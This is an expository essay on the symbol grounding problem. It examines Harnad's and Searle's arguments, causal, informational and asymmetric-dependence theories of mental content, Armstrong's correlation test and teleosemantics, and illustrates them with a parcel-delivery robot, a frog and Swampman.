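# Symbol grounding through causal interaction: what it can and cannot give an agent's representations

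## How symbols inside a machine could come to mean anything

In the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence, the symbol grounding problem is the problem of explaining how the symbols inside a machine could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read them. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the standard statement of the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). A natural answer is that symbols get their meaning through causal interaction, in which the environment changes the machine's internal states and the machine's actions change the environment. On this view, a symbol comes to stand for doors because the machine and doors affect each other.

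A robot that delivers parcels in an apartment building might have an internal state for "door open", a goal "parcel delivered", a rule that it may make only authorised deliveries, and a count of the parcels it has left. A symbol, in the broad sense used here, is any internal state or mark that a system uses to stand for something, whether a word, a logical token or a pattern of activations in a neural network. A symbol's content is what it is about, and its referent is the thing, property or state of affairs it picks out. An engineer reading the robot's log can easily give the content of all four symbols. It is harder to say whether they would be about anything if nobody were there to read the log.

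A symbol has derived meaning when it means something only because someone interprets it, as with the print in a book. Underived meaning, which Harnad calls intrinsic, needs no interpreter, and people can easily credit a machine with it too soon. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, pointed out that people say an automatic door "knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell". He argued that people find it natural to lend tools human states of mind because tools are extensions of human purposes. People are tempted to treat the delivery robot the same way, though it is a much more elaborate tool.

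### Rules that respond only to shape

Harnad's problem concerns symbol systems in a strict sense. A symbol system contains arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, and explicit rules for manipulating them. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens, and they combine and recombine tokens based only on their shapes. Some tokens are primitive and others are strings of primitives. A reader can systematically interpret the entire system, taking its parts to stand for objects or describe states of affairs. A thermostat is not a symbol system in this sense because, although an observer can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", that rule appears nowhere inside it.

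Because the program's rules operate only on the shapes of symbols, they don't use our interpretation of them. Suppose the robot's planning program contains the rule "if DOOR-OPEN and HAS-PARCEL, then GO-FORWARD". If we replace the three labels throughout with G17, G40 and G3, the program will run exactly as before, but a reader will no longer be able to tell what the rule is about. So whatever meaning the English labels carried came from the person reading them. Harnad thought researchers constantly fooled themselves about this, and he suggested training computers (and the apes in language experiments) with Chinese code to keep experimenters from over-interpreting the results.

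His main illustration also uses Chinese. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a second language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary alone. They look up the entry for "zebra" and find the characters for "horse" and "stripes", look those up, and find more characters. Harnad thought this difficult but not hopeless, since people who decipher ancient languages do something similar by drawing on a first language and their knowledge of the world. In the second version, the learner has no first language. Harnad thought this impossible, and he added in a footnote that even the whole of Chinese literature would not help. A purely symbolic machine is in the position of this second learner.

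The dictionary case shows only that a learner could not find out what the words mean. The words still have a meaning, thanks to the people who speak Chinese. The conclusion about machines needs a further premise, that a purely symbolic machine contains nothing else that could give its symbols a meaning of their own. This seems right for a machine made only of tokens and rules. It is less obvious for the robot, because a camera sets G17 and still does so after the labels are changed. Harnad knew the reply that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world "in the right way". He answered that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition, and that attaching a few sensors does not solve it.

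Searle's Chinese Room partly inspired Harnad. Searle imagines himself locked in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese characters by shape, so well that people outside take his written answers for a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and he concludes that no computer understands Chinese just by running a program.

Searle asks about understanding, while Harnad asks how a symbol can have a meaning that does not come from a reader. Harnad's question arises whether or not the machine understands anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) draws two further contrasts. On its reading, Searle attacked neural networks as well as rule-based programs, while Harnad's problem applied only to rule-based ones. It also takes Searle to have meant to cast doubt on real machine intelligence in general, whereas Harnad thought his problem could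 be solved. The original texts overlap somewhat more than these contrasts suggest, since Harnad presents the Chinese Room as an example of his own problem, and Searle's conclusion covers intentionality (the property of being about something) as well as understanding.

### Harnad's proposal

Harnad's solution builds up from the senses, starting with iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the sense organs. When a horse casts a shape on the retina, the icon preserves that shape. A system can compare icons to tell two inputs apart and judge how similar they are. It cannot yet identify anything as a horse, because there are too many icons and those of one category blend into those of the next.

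To identify things, a system needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish a category's members from things the system might confuse with them. A few of these feature detectors may be innate, but evolution could not have provided one for every category, so a system must learn most of them. Harnad proposed neural networks for this learning. The network receives icons along with feedback about their correct names, and adjusts its connections until it gives the right names. "Horse" is then an elementary symbol, connected to horses by a detector.

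The last step is composition. A system with detectors for horses and for stripes can define "zebra" as "horse & stripes", and so could recognise the first zebra it saw. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Harnad thought that the rest of a natural language could be grounded in the same way. The robot might learn one detector for doors and another for openings, and combine them to form "door open".

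On this account, meaning arises when the names attached to detectors combine into propositions, such as the proposition that this animal is a horse. The icons and detectors don't mean anything by themselves. An icon means a horse no more than the image in a camera does, and a set of named detectors is only "an inert taxonomy". Harnad then proposed two tests for whether a system's symbols have meanings of their own. The system must meet the definition of a symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to.

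Harnad qualifies his account in the footnotes. In one, he admits that composition also needs logical words such as "not", "and" and "all". The definition of "zebra" already uses one of these, "&", which no detector supplies. He leaves motor skills aside, assuming that what he says about sensing will carry over to acting, so the paper offers much more on how the world affects an agent than on how the agent affects the world. Harnad also considers the possibility that people learned the word "gold" entirely from samples of fool's gold. On his view, it would still have been the right word for what they were trying to pick out, so its referent can't simply be whatever sets off the detector. He was interested in how people could correct such a mistake, and did not try to explain what makes real gold the referent before they do.

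Grounding may not matter to someone who just wants parcels delivered. Harnad granted that it is a problem only for people who model minds, and that an engineer whose ungrounded program does everything required has no reason to ask for more. But he suspected that grounded systems would perform better, especially in robotics and machine vision.

### Five senses of "grounding"

Researchers now use the word "grounding" for several quite different things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five of them. The robot's symbol "door" can serve as the example for each:

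- Referential grounding connects a symbol to what it is about, without an interpreter. It would connect "door" to the actual door of flat 12.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a symbol to sensory and motor representations in the same system, here to stored camera views of doors and to the arm movement for pushing one.
- Relational grounding connects a symbol to other symbols, as when the robot can infer from "door" to "has a hinge".
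- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they have understood each other. The robot might ask a resident whether "the back door" means the one by the bins.
- Epistemic grounding connects a symbol to a store of information, such as a database entry with the door's width and type of lock.

Only referential grounding connects a symbol to the door itself. Camera views and motor commands are further internal states, so we still need to explain what makes them about doors. The same is true of "hinge" and the database entry. A conversation with a resident helps the two parties settle on a shared referent, but only if their words and thoughts already have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow one exception, for logical words. The meaning of "and" may consist entirely in the inferences it permits, in which case it need not connect to any object in the world. Cojocariu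 (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts the elimination of the other four senses of grounding but maintains that the grounding problem for language models remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière class Harnad's proposal as sensorimotor grounding and conclude that it fails to solve his own problem. This is a little harsh, because Harnad does say how icons and detectors relate to horses. He says the connection is purely causal and results from a history of interactions with them. But he also says there is "no problem" about this connection, and on this point the criticism is fair. Many things cause any given state of the robot's camera, and the fact that doors are among them doesn't by itself make the state about doors. The causal approach is still attractive because causation holds whether or not anybody interprets it. An account of where meaning comes from has to start from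 relations like that, or it will presuppose what it is meant to explain.

Referential grounding also doesn't require understanding or consciousness. A state can have content even if nobody understands that content and there is no conscious experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this explicit, and one of their examples is the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. These are good candidates for states with content of their own, though nobody would say that such a cell understands edges. Harnad likewise warned that passing his two tests would not guarantee what he called subjective meaning. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's later accounts of meaning tie understanding closely to consciousness, and Harnad seems to follow him in this. Even so, we can ask whether "door open" refers to an open door without first deciding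 whether the robot has experiences.

### Three claims about causal interaction

"Symbols get their meaning from causal interaction" can mean at least three things. One is the sufficiency claim, that the right kind of causal interaction is enough to give some symbols a referent. Among the robot's symbols, "door open" is the best candidate, because open doors activate it and the robot can open and close doors itself. A defender of the claim still has to explain why the symbol refers to the open door and not to the camera image of it, or to "open door or large mirror" if mirrors also activate it.

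Searle rejected the sufficiency claim ten years before Harnad's paper, in reply to critics who proposed putting the computer inside a robot. He imagined himself in the room again, except that some of the incoming characters now come from a television camera and some of the outgoing ones drive the robot's limbs. He knows none of this and keeps matching shapes. Searle concluded that the camera and motors add neither understanding nor intentionality. His argument about understanding is persuasive, at least for the man in the room, but the conclusion about intentionality doesn't follow from it. The man's ignorance of where the characters come from is evidence about what he understands, but if a state can have content that nobody understands, the characters from the camera may still refer to something.

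The necessity claim is that a system's symbols have no referents unless that system has itself interacted causally with the world. This is the claim disputed in arguments about language models, which may learn from text alone. It could be false even if the sufficiency claim is true, because symbols might also get their referents another way, such as through the words of people who have handled the things in question. Conversely, causal interaction might be necessary but not sufficient, if a symbol also needs the right history or the right use within the system.

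The coverage claim is that every meaningful symbol either gets its grounding from causal interaction or consists of symbols that do. The robot's other three symbols are possible counterexamples. The goal "parcel delivered" guides the robot before the delivery happens, so the delivery cannot have caused the goal. An authorised delivery may look exactly the same to the camera as an unauthorised one. Parcels press on the robot's gripper, but the number three cannot, and when the count is zero there are no parcels to press on it. Perhaps each of these symbols is a compound of simpler ones that have causal grounding, as "zebra" is for Harnad. If even one is meaningful and is not such a compound, the coverage claim is false, even if causal contact is both sufficient and necessary for "door open". Coverage might also hold where necessity does not, because all meaning might trace back to somebody's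 interaction with the world, but not necessarily the robot's.

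## Causal connection and the question of which cause a symbol refers to

The simplest form of the sufficiency claim is that a symbol means whatever causes it. The robot's "door open" state would then mean that a door is open, because open doors switch it on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a 1977 paper by the philosopher Dennis Stampe did much to start modern interest in this idea. Suppose someone photographs Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photo is of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Likeness can't make it a picture of her, because it looks just as much like Trudy.

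Some effects also carry information about their causes. Twelve rings in a tree stump indicate twelve years of growth, and smoke in a forest indicates fire. This sort of meaning can't be false, because if the smoke means fire, there is a fire. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well, and beliefs can likewise be false without losing their meaning. So a causal theory has to explain how connections like the one between smoke and fire can give rise to symbols that can be wrong. It also can't rely on an engineer's intentions, because those already have content.

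### Glass doors and camera images

Suppose the building's lobby has a glass door. During the day the glass shows reflections, and the robot correctly treats the door as closed. At night the reflections vanish, the closed door triggers the robot's "door open" state, and the robot drives into the glass. We would naturally say that the state was false. The simple theory implies that it was true, because closed glass doors are among the state's causes and therefore part of what it means. The state means "open door or closed glass door", and a closed glass door was there. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this difficulty the disjunction problem. The usual example is a symbol for dogs that distant foxes also trigger.

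If everything that switches on a symbol becomes part of its content, the symbol can never be false, in the lobby or anywhere else. Calling it true then adds nothing to the fact that something switched it on, so the theory has only renamed causation. The theory also rules out the obvious explanation of the collision, that the robot represented an opening that wasn't there. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, allow that a few beliefs may have contents that are never false, but they hold that a theory goes too far if it makes misrepresentation impossible.

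Some stray causes, though, involve no error. A resident might ask the robot "Is the front door open?" and the question might activate the state while the robot works out what to check. We still don't want the state to mean "open door or question about a door". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* give the example of the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which can call up a thought of dogs without causing any false belief. Conversely, Robert Cummins observes in *Covariance II* that not all cats cause the symbol for cats, and the robot will likewise miss some open doors.

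The distality problem arises even for a robot that never misses a door or hits one. A resident opens a door, the door stands open, light from it forms an image in the camera, and the image switches on the state. Each step helps to cause the state, so a causal theory has to explain why the state refers to the open door rather than to the resident's push or the image. Roche and Sober use time to distinguish this problem from the disjunction problem. The rival to "open door" holds at the same moment in the disjunction problem, while the rivals in the distality problem are earlier and later links in one causal chain. A robot can acceptably have some symbols for its own camera images, such as one for a blurred picture, but a theory has failed if it makes all the robot's symbols refer to images.

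### Certainty and normal conditions

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske replaced plain causation with a stricter relation taken from information theory. Write B for "the state is on", X for "a door is open", and Pr(X | B) for the probability of X given B. As Roche and Sober report the condition, the state has X as its content only if

Pr(X | B) = 1 > Pr(X).

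In words, when the state is on, it is certain that a door is open, which was not certain before. Dretske added, roughly, that X must be the most specific claim that passes this test. Otherwise the state might mean only "there is a door".

This result no longer holds after a night in the lobby, where closed glass doors sometimes switch on the state. Pr(X | B) then falls below 1, while "open door or closed glass door" keeps its probability of 1 and becomes the content. Dretske's answer was to count only the probabilities that hold during a training period, when a teacher makes sure that the state comes on only for open doors, in good light and without trick cases. The state acquires its content during that period, so it is in error if a closed glass door switches it on later.

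Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, since children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before they settle on the correct use. This matters less for a robot whose engineers fix its neural network on a known date. His other objection applies fully to the robot. If somebody had shown it the lobby at night during training, the state would have come on. So it seems to have learned "open door or glass door at night" just as much as "open door", unless we appeal to what the teacher wanted it to learn, which already has content. Dretske could insist that only the cases that occurred in training count, but then the most specific claim that fits them all is probably something like "open door in daylight in the training building", which is too narrow.

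The training period also doesn't solve the problem of distality. Throughout training, the state turns on only through a camera image. If the state being on guarantees that a door is open, it also guarantees that there is a suitable image, so the condition can't establish that the state refers to the door rather than the image.

Stampe had suggested a different restriction, that a symbol means whatever causes it under normal conditions. A tree adds one ring a year in normal weather, and a season so bad that it adds none doesn't change what the rings indicate. For the robot, normal conditions might be daylight, a clean lens and a distance of two metres. The lobby door fools the robot only at night, so the door isn't part of what the state means, and the collision counts as an error. If a cleaner pane also fooled the robot by day, a defender of this view might accept that the state means something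 broader, such as "doorway with a clear view through it".

Fodor asked why the content should then be "open door" and not "open door in daylight at two metres", since the daylight and the distance also contribute to the effect. He also asked why a state that means "open door" by day should keep that meaning at night. Someone could treat darkness as the normal condition for a second content, "open door or closed glass door". To rule this out, we need to say what makes conditions normal. Defining them as the conditions in which the robot gets doors right would assume that the state is about doors. Some philosophers appeal instead to the function that selection or training gave the state. Normal conditions still don't solve the problem of distality, which is whether the state refers to the door or to its image, because an open door produces an image in perfect light too.

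### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he published in 1987 and revised in 1990, drops the search for special occasions and compares the causal connections themselves. The intuition is that glass doors switch on the state only because open doors do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, a symbol means "open door" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that open doors cause the symbol.
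2. If anything else causes the symbol, its doing so depends on the law about open doors, and that law does not depend on it in return.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the law about open doors would at once break the other connections.

Fodor needed the third condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean food. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for meaning, so symbols such as "+" can still have meaning even though their referents can't cause anything.

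Suppose we fit the robot with an ultrasonic sensor that detects glass. Closed glass doors no longer switch on the state, but open doors still do. If we instead stopped the robot from responding to open doors, closed glass doors would presumably lose their effect too, since they switched on the state only because they looked open. The response to glass doors therefore depends on the response to open doors, but not the reverse. We can conclude, without appealing to a teacher or normal conditions, that the state means "open door" and that the robot was wrong in the lobby.

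This works only if the two causes can be told apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't distinguish and called "jade". Breaking either mineral's connection to the symbol would break the other's, so each connection depends on the other and the symbol can mean neither mineral. It can't mean jade in general either, because that connection and the other two also depend on each other. A robot with only a camera may have the same problem on a dark night, when open doors and closed glass doors look identical to it.

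A simpler case is a bigger problem because it breaks the second condition. A technician with a laptop can switch on the "door open" state by writing to the robot's memory, and could do so even if open doors had no effect on that state. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa made this objection about brains, where microelectrodes could activate a state directly. The objection is stronger for computers, since a programmer can directly set almost any state in one.

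Fodor himself discussed the difficulty with distality. Suppose open doors produced just one kind of camera image. If that image stopped switching on the state, open doors would stop too. But if we changed how open doors look, they would no longer switch on the state, while the old image still would. So the door's connection to the state depends on the image's, and by Fodor's conditions the state means the image. In reality, open doors produce many kinds of image, and breaking one image's connection need not break the door's, because the others sustain it. But we can also break the door's connection without breaking any of the images'. Then there is no single connection on which all the others depend, and the theory gives the state no meaning.

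It is also unclear why the dependence exists. For people, the natural explanation is that a fox makes us think "dog" because we mistake it for a dog, but this presupposes that the thought means "dog". A robot's designer can explain the lobby case without mentioning meaning, by saying that the two doors look alike. But then both connections depend on a shared appearance, so the image is again a candidate for what the symbol refers to.

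### Rupert's best test theory

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, proposed that a basic symbol refers to the natural kind that is most efficient at causing it. For Rupert, a natural kind is any kind useful to the successful sciences, excluding sciences that already explain things in terms of thought and meaning. Rupert measures efficiency by a kind's success rate, which is the number of times its members caused the symbol divided by the number of times they caused any symbol in the same subject.

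The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an imaginary subject who has met three kinds of thing. One of the subject's symbols has this record:

| Kind | Encounters | Times the symbol fired | Success rate | Share of all firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 4 | 67% | 50% |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 100% | 37.5% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 25% | 12.5% |

The first kind causes the symbol most often, but the symbol refers to the second. The first kind has the highest figure in the final column partly because the subject has met it twice as often, and how common a thing is should not decide what a symbol means. The success rate removes that advantage by measuring, for each kind separately, how reliably its members set off the symbol. Rupert guesses that horses cause perhaps 5% of his own "horse" thoughts, most of which come from conversation or from other thoughts. But when a horse makes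 him think of something, he thinks "horse" more than 99% of the time. A cow on a dark night may also cause the thought, but cows nearly always cause other thoughts, so the symbol refers to horses and the cow has caused an error.

The same method rules out causes that are always present. The robot's battery contributes to every state the robot is in, so only a small fraction of its effects are "door open" states, and its success rate for that state is low. Rupert's own example is the human heart. The technician's laptop is a problem only if someone actually uses it, because the method counts only the subject's actual history. Rupert also accepts that when two kinds have nearly equal success rates, well above the rest, the symbol refers to both, as with jadeite and nephrite.

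Simply merging two kinds can't produce the highest success rate. The first and second kinds in the table have a combined rate of 7 out of 9, or 78%, which is lower than the second kind's own rate. But a carefully chosen combination can have the highest rate. "Horses, or cows in just the conditions that make them look like horses" should have a success rate at least as high as that of "horses". Rupert excludes such combinations by admitting only natural kinds as candidates, on the grounds that no science has a use for a category like that.

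Doors are not a natural kind either, so under this restriction the theory does not directly determine what "door open" refers to. Rupert intended it only for a few basic symbols that appear early in life, such as an infant's symbol for "object", and left further principles to explain how people build on them. The theory can be wrong even within its range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a small child may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on meeting an actual pig. By Rupert's measure, the child's symbol for pigs would then refer to the question rather than to pigs.

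### Why the nearer cause has the higher success rate

Camera images are not a natural kind, and Rupert may need that fact to keep them out. Suppose that an open door gives the robot a suitable image 90% of the time. The image then switches on the state 95% of the time, and without the image the state comes on only 2% of the time. The door affects the state only through the image, so the probability of the state given an open door is

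0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.857.

That is less than the image's 0.95. This doesn't depend on the exact figures, because the door's rate is an average of the rate with the image and the rate without it, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. Roche and Sober prove the general result for any chain in which each link makes the next more likely and affects the symbol only through that next link. Engineers find both doors and camera images useful, so if we relax Rupert's restriction enough to let in doors, it is hard to see how to keep out camera images.

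We could reverse the measure and look for whatever is most probable given that the state is on. This can help select the distal cause. An open door may produce a thousand slightly different images, each unlikely on a given occasion, so the door can be more probable than any one of them. But the disjunction problem returns, because "open door or closed glass door" is always at least as probable as "open door". The set of all thousand images may also be more probable than the door.

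Roche and Sober call solving both problems at once the hard problem. They examined seven basic theories that rely only on causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them, and none solved it. One of the seven requires only that the symbol and its referent raise each other's probability. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, note that this obviously leaves room for error, since things can be correlated without always occurring together. But every link in the causal chain raises the symbol's probability, so the theory doesn't determine whether the symbol refers to the door or the image. Roche and Sober found one odd formula, built from squared probabilities, that passed both of their tests, but it failed once they added the realistic assumption that each of the two rival causes makes the symbol more likely.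 They leave open that a causal theory might succeed by adding something other than probabilities.

One such addition requires a constancy mechanism, which keeps a perceptual state steady while the image changes with angle, distance or light. In 2018 the philosopher Peter Schulte proposed that a perceptual state refers to a distant object only if such a mechanism produces it and two further conditions hold. This suits the robot, since "door open" should stay on as it rolls past the doorway and the image shifts. A reply to Schulte, *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, objects that the core of the proposal is a narrower version of one Dretske made in 1986, that Schulte gives no argument for narrowing it, and that the condition he adds to deal with a disjunction problem is ad hoc.

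### Armstrong's correlation test

In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong counts a variable inside an agent as a symbol for a variable outside it, within a given set of environments, if and only if knowing the first lets us predict the second well there. One measure of this is mutual information, the amount that learning one variable reduces our uncertainty about the other. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) therefore thinks we should ask what an agent's symbols are "grounded as, and in what contexts", which has answers that come in degrees, instead of the usual question of whether they are grounded at all.

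Armstrong's main example is a greenhouse that should be empty. Opening its door breaks a circuit and sets off an alarm. The alarm detects intruders who use the door, but it misses a burglar who climbs through a window, and it also goes off when the wind blows the door open. A heat-sensing camera works in more situations, but it fails if someone sprays its lens or a bear wanders in. A human guard is harder to fool, and a person with plenty of money who cares only about catching intruders is harder still. A detector that works in more situations can still fail where a simpler one works. For example, a burglar who sprays the lens and then uses the door escapes the camera but trips the alarm. No detector works everywhere, so none has a perfect grounding. But the guard's judgement that someone is inside is much more plausibly about intruders than the alarm signal is. The signal tracks the broken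 circuit far more closely than it tracks burglars, so Armstrong concludes that if it means anything, it means something closer to the broken circuit.

Correlation can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with grounding. A meteorologist who wants to know a room's temperature will notice if the thermometer is lying in the sun, or if its display has failed and is flashing 99.99, and will correct for it. The next day the same meteorologist, now off duty, offers only a vague impression, which tracks the temperature badly. Nobody would say that the meteorologist's concept of temperature lost its referent overnight. Armstrong suggests asking how well the estimate would track the temperature if the meteorologist cared, or else examining the meteorologist's model of how temperature behaves. Either change makes the test measure what an agent can track, which may differ from what it happens to be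 tracking. Armstrong admits that deciding which mistakes show a lack of understanding is partly a matter of judgement.

The test handles the disjunction problem fairly well. If a neural network is trained only on black cats and white dogs, its output is an equally good symbol for "cat" and for "black", and Armstrong holds that there is no further fact about which it means within that training set. Testing the network on a white cat or a black dog separates the two meanings. Similarly, we can test the robot in buildings with many glass doors. If closed glass doors only occasionally switch on the state, the state will predict "open door" better than "open door or closed glass door", and the collisions will count as errors about open doors.

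But it leaves the distality problem open. Roche and Sober tested a theory based on mutual information and found that it could handle disjunctions but not distal causes. If the door affects the robot's state only through the image, the data processing inequality implies that the state shares at least as much information with the image as with the door. Using a wider range of environments helps up to a point. If an agent can check for a door by sight, touch or sonar, its state may track the door more closely than it tracks any single signal. But it will still track the complete record of its sensory signals at least as closely as it tracks the door. A caretaker can therefore use the robot's state as evidence about doors, and a technician testing the camera can use it as evidence about images. The correlations give no reason to think that the state is about doors rather than images.

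## Selection history as a way to fix reference and explain error

Correlations show what the robot's state occurs with, but not why the robot has that state. Suppose the robot learned to navigate by trial and error, and training kept the "door open" state because it helped the robot get through doorways. Camera images helped guide the robot, but getting through depended on the door actually being open. According to teleosemantics, a family of theories that use this kind of history, a symbol's content depends on the function that selection gave it, whether through evolution, learning or training.

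### How a function makes error possible

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped animals survive, so only the pumping explains why animals now have hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the noise is a side effect. A thing can have a function it fails to perform, as a damaged heart does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), all teleosemantic theories derive the difference between correct and incorrect representation from functions of this kind.

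Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, gives the example of a mutation that makes a nerve cell in the visual system respond to the edges of objects, so that its activity carries information about edges. An animal with this cell finds its way around better than its rivals and leaves more offspring. This type of cell spreads through the population because it carries that information, and so it acquires the function of indicating edges. If a bright flash sets off such a cell, the cell falsely represents an edge. This is so even if flashes have always set off these cells, because responding to flashes never helped the animals and doesn't explain why the cells spread.

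Trial-and-error learning, like evolution, can give a state a function by keeping it after it has led to success. A car's fuel gauge gets its function from its designer's intentions, but natural selection has no intentions, so it can give a state a function that doesn't depend on what anybody already means.

Dretske, whose earlier theory relied on certainty, adopted this approach in 1986 and found a difficulty with it. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud that is almost free of oxygen, where they thrive. Someone with a bar magnet can lure them upwards to their deaths. Whether the magnets then misrepresent anything depends on whether their function is to indicate the oxygen-free mud or only the local magnetic field, which they indicated correctly. Selection doesn't settle this, because the bacteria reached the mud by following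 the field, so it favoured indicating both. This is another case of the distality problem. Dretske's solution was to require that a creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of nearby signals could be what its state is about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this seems to deny content to innate perception.

### What the frog's state is about

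The standard test case is a frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving thing, including a pellet on a wire. In the wild such things are usually flies, and eating them keeps the frog alive. The visual state that triggers the snap might therefore mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Whether the frog is mistaken about the pellet depends on which of these the state means.

Fodor argued that selection can't determine whether a frog's representation refers to flies or to small dark moving things. If all the small dark moving things around the frog were flies, snapping at one would be exactly as useful as snapping at the other. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, replies that selection is a causal process, and that the prey's being small and black does not cause the frog to survive. This is a good reply, but the prey's appearance still played a part in the process.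 It triggered the snap, which caught the prey, which fed the frog. All of these steps contributed to selection, and the main versions of teleosemantics differ over which of them fixes the content.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains what a state represents by looking at the systems that use it, which she calls its consumers. David Papineau illustrates this in *Teleosemantics* with the alarm calls of monkeys. One call makes the monkeys that hear it run into the trees, which is the right response to a leopard, so the call means that there is a leopard. Another makes them look up, which is the right response to an eagle. In the frog, the consumer is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue, and its function is to get food. In the past, the mechanism got food when the state coincided with food in the right place, so the state means "food there", and snapping at a pellet is an error.

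On this account the state isn't about the image on the retina, because a retinal image can't feed a frog. The state also doesn't have to be reliable. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger, and other beavers dive for cover. Suppose that only one slap in ten signals real danger, that a dive costs a beaver 1 unit of fitness, and that diving from real danger saves it 100. On average, a dive then gains

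0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9 units.

Selection would keep the slap as a signal even though it is usually false. A theory that defines the slap's meaning as whatever most probably accompanies it would get this case wrong.

But the frog needed oxygen as well as food, and the fly had to be free of disease. Karen Neander objected that Millikan's account gives the state absurdly detailed content, such as "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Defenders can exclude oxygen because it is present whether or not the state is on. Millikan excludes infections and crows because no signal reaching the frog's eye carries information about them, so the visual system can't have the function of indicating them. This reply makes the content depend partly on what the visual system can detect.

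Neander holds that a perceptual state refers to whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to, where responding means that the thing causes the state. The frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nutritional value, so evolution cannot have selected it for responding to food. Evolution selected it for responding to small, dark, moving things, so the state refers to those. The frog therefore makes no mistake about the pellet. But a frog with certain kinds of brain damage will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, and those are errors.

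Neander adds a means-end condition to exclude the retinal image. Selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Some critics doubt that this condition is consistent with the rest of her theory. Schulte argues that it is, but that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, possibly including smell.

Paul Pietroski sharpens the disagreement with Millikan by inventing a species, the kimus. Kimus were colour-blind until a mutation gave them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's account implies that the state means "no snorfs here", even if no living kimu has seen a snorf. Yet a kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorfs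 if someone planted a red flag among them. Neander's account gives the more natural answer, "red".

Shea sides with Millikan about the kimus, and thinks that intuitions about such simple creatures deserve little weight. Shea's own account begins with what a system achieves. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

1. The system produces the outcome in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of different circumstances.
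2. Producing the outcome in the past helps to explain why the system still does so, through natural selection, learning from feedback or the survival of the individual organism. Deliberate design can also meet this condition, but then the content is derived.

When a system exploits a state's correlations, the state's content is the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system performs its task. The frog's task is to catch a fly at a certain place. The state's correlation with flies at that place directly explains how the frog does this, while its correlation with a pattern on the retina helps only because the pattern correlates with flies. The state therefore means that something "flyish" is there. Shea leaves open whether "flyish" means a fly in the biologist's sense or any flying, nutritious object, because a system this simple may have no more exact content.

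One of Shea's arguments against Neander is that content should help explain an animal's failures. A toad that moves to a place full of small dark moving things that aren't flies will go hungry. If its states mean only "small dark moving thing", they are all true, so they don't help explain why. Neander's choice of content suits a different question, how the toad's visual system picks out prey. Both questions are reasonable, but if the content depends on which one we ask, selection history alone hasn't fixed it.

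### Swampman

These accounts all make content depend on the past, and the best-known objection to that is the Swampman case, which the philosopher Donald Davidson introduced in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. Swampman talks to Davidson's friends and family, and none of them notices a difference. Since Swampman has no history of selection, standard teleosemantics implies that he has no beliefs. Ryder calls this probably the most common reason for rejecting the teleological approach.

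Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition about Swampman is mistaken. We can imagine that he has beliefs even if having beliefs requires a history, just as people could once imagine water that wasn't H2O, though if water is H2O, there could be no such thing. As Richmond (2025) explains in *What really lives in the swamp?*, their reasoning is that a scientific category groups things that are alike for a good reason. Real people are alike because they share an evolutionary history, but Swampman is like them only by accident, so he doesn't belong in the category. Shea finds this incomplete because it doesn't explain why having beliefs depends on history when falling doesn't. If Swampman went off a cliff, he would fall as Davidson would, whatever his origins.

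Richmond agrees that we can't just assume Swampman has representations, but thinks the thought experiment can still help us test what our explanations rely on. Suppose a student concludes that quantum mechanics needs conscious observers, because physicists talk about observation. We can ask the student to imagine a laboratory that appears by chance in a universe without consciousness. The physicists' explanations would work just as well there, so they don't depend on consciousness. By the same reasoning, if psychological explanations work as well for Swampman as for Davidson, they don't depend on selection history.

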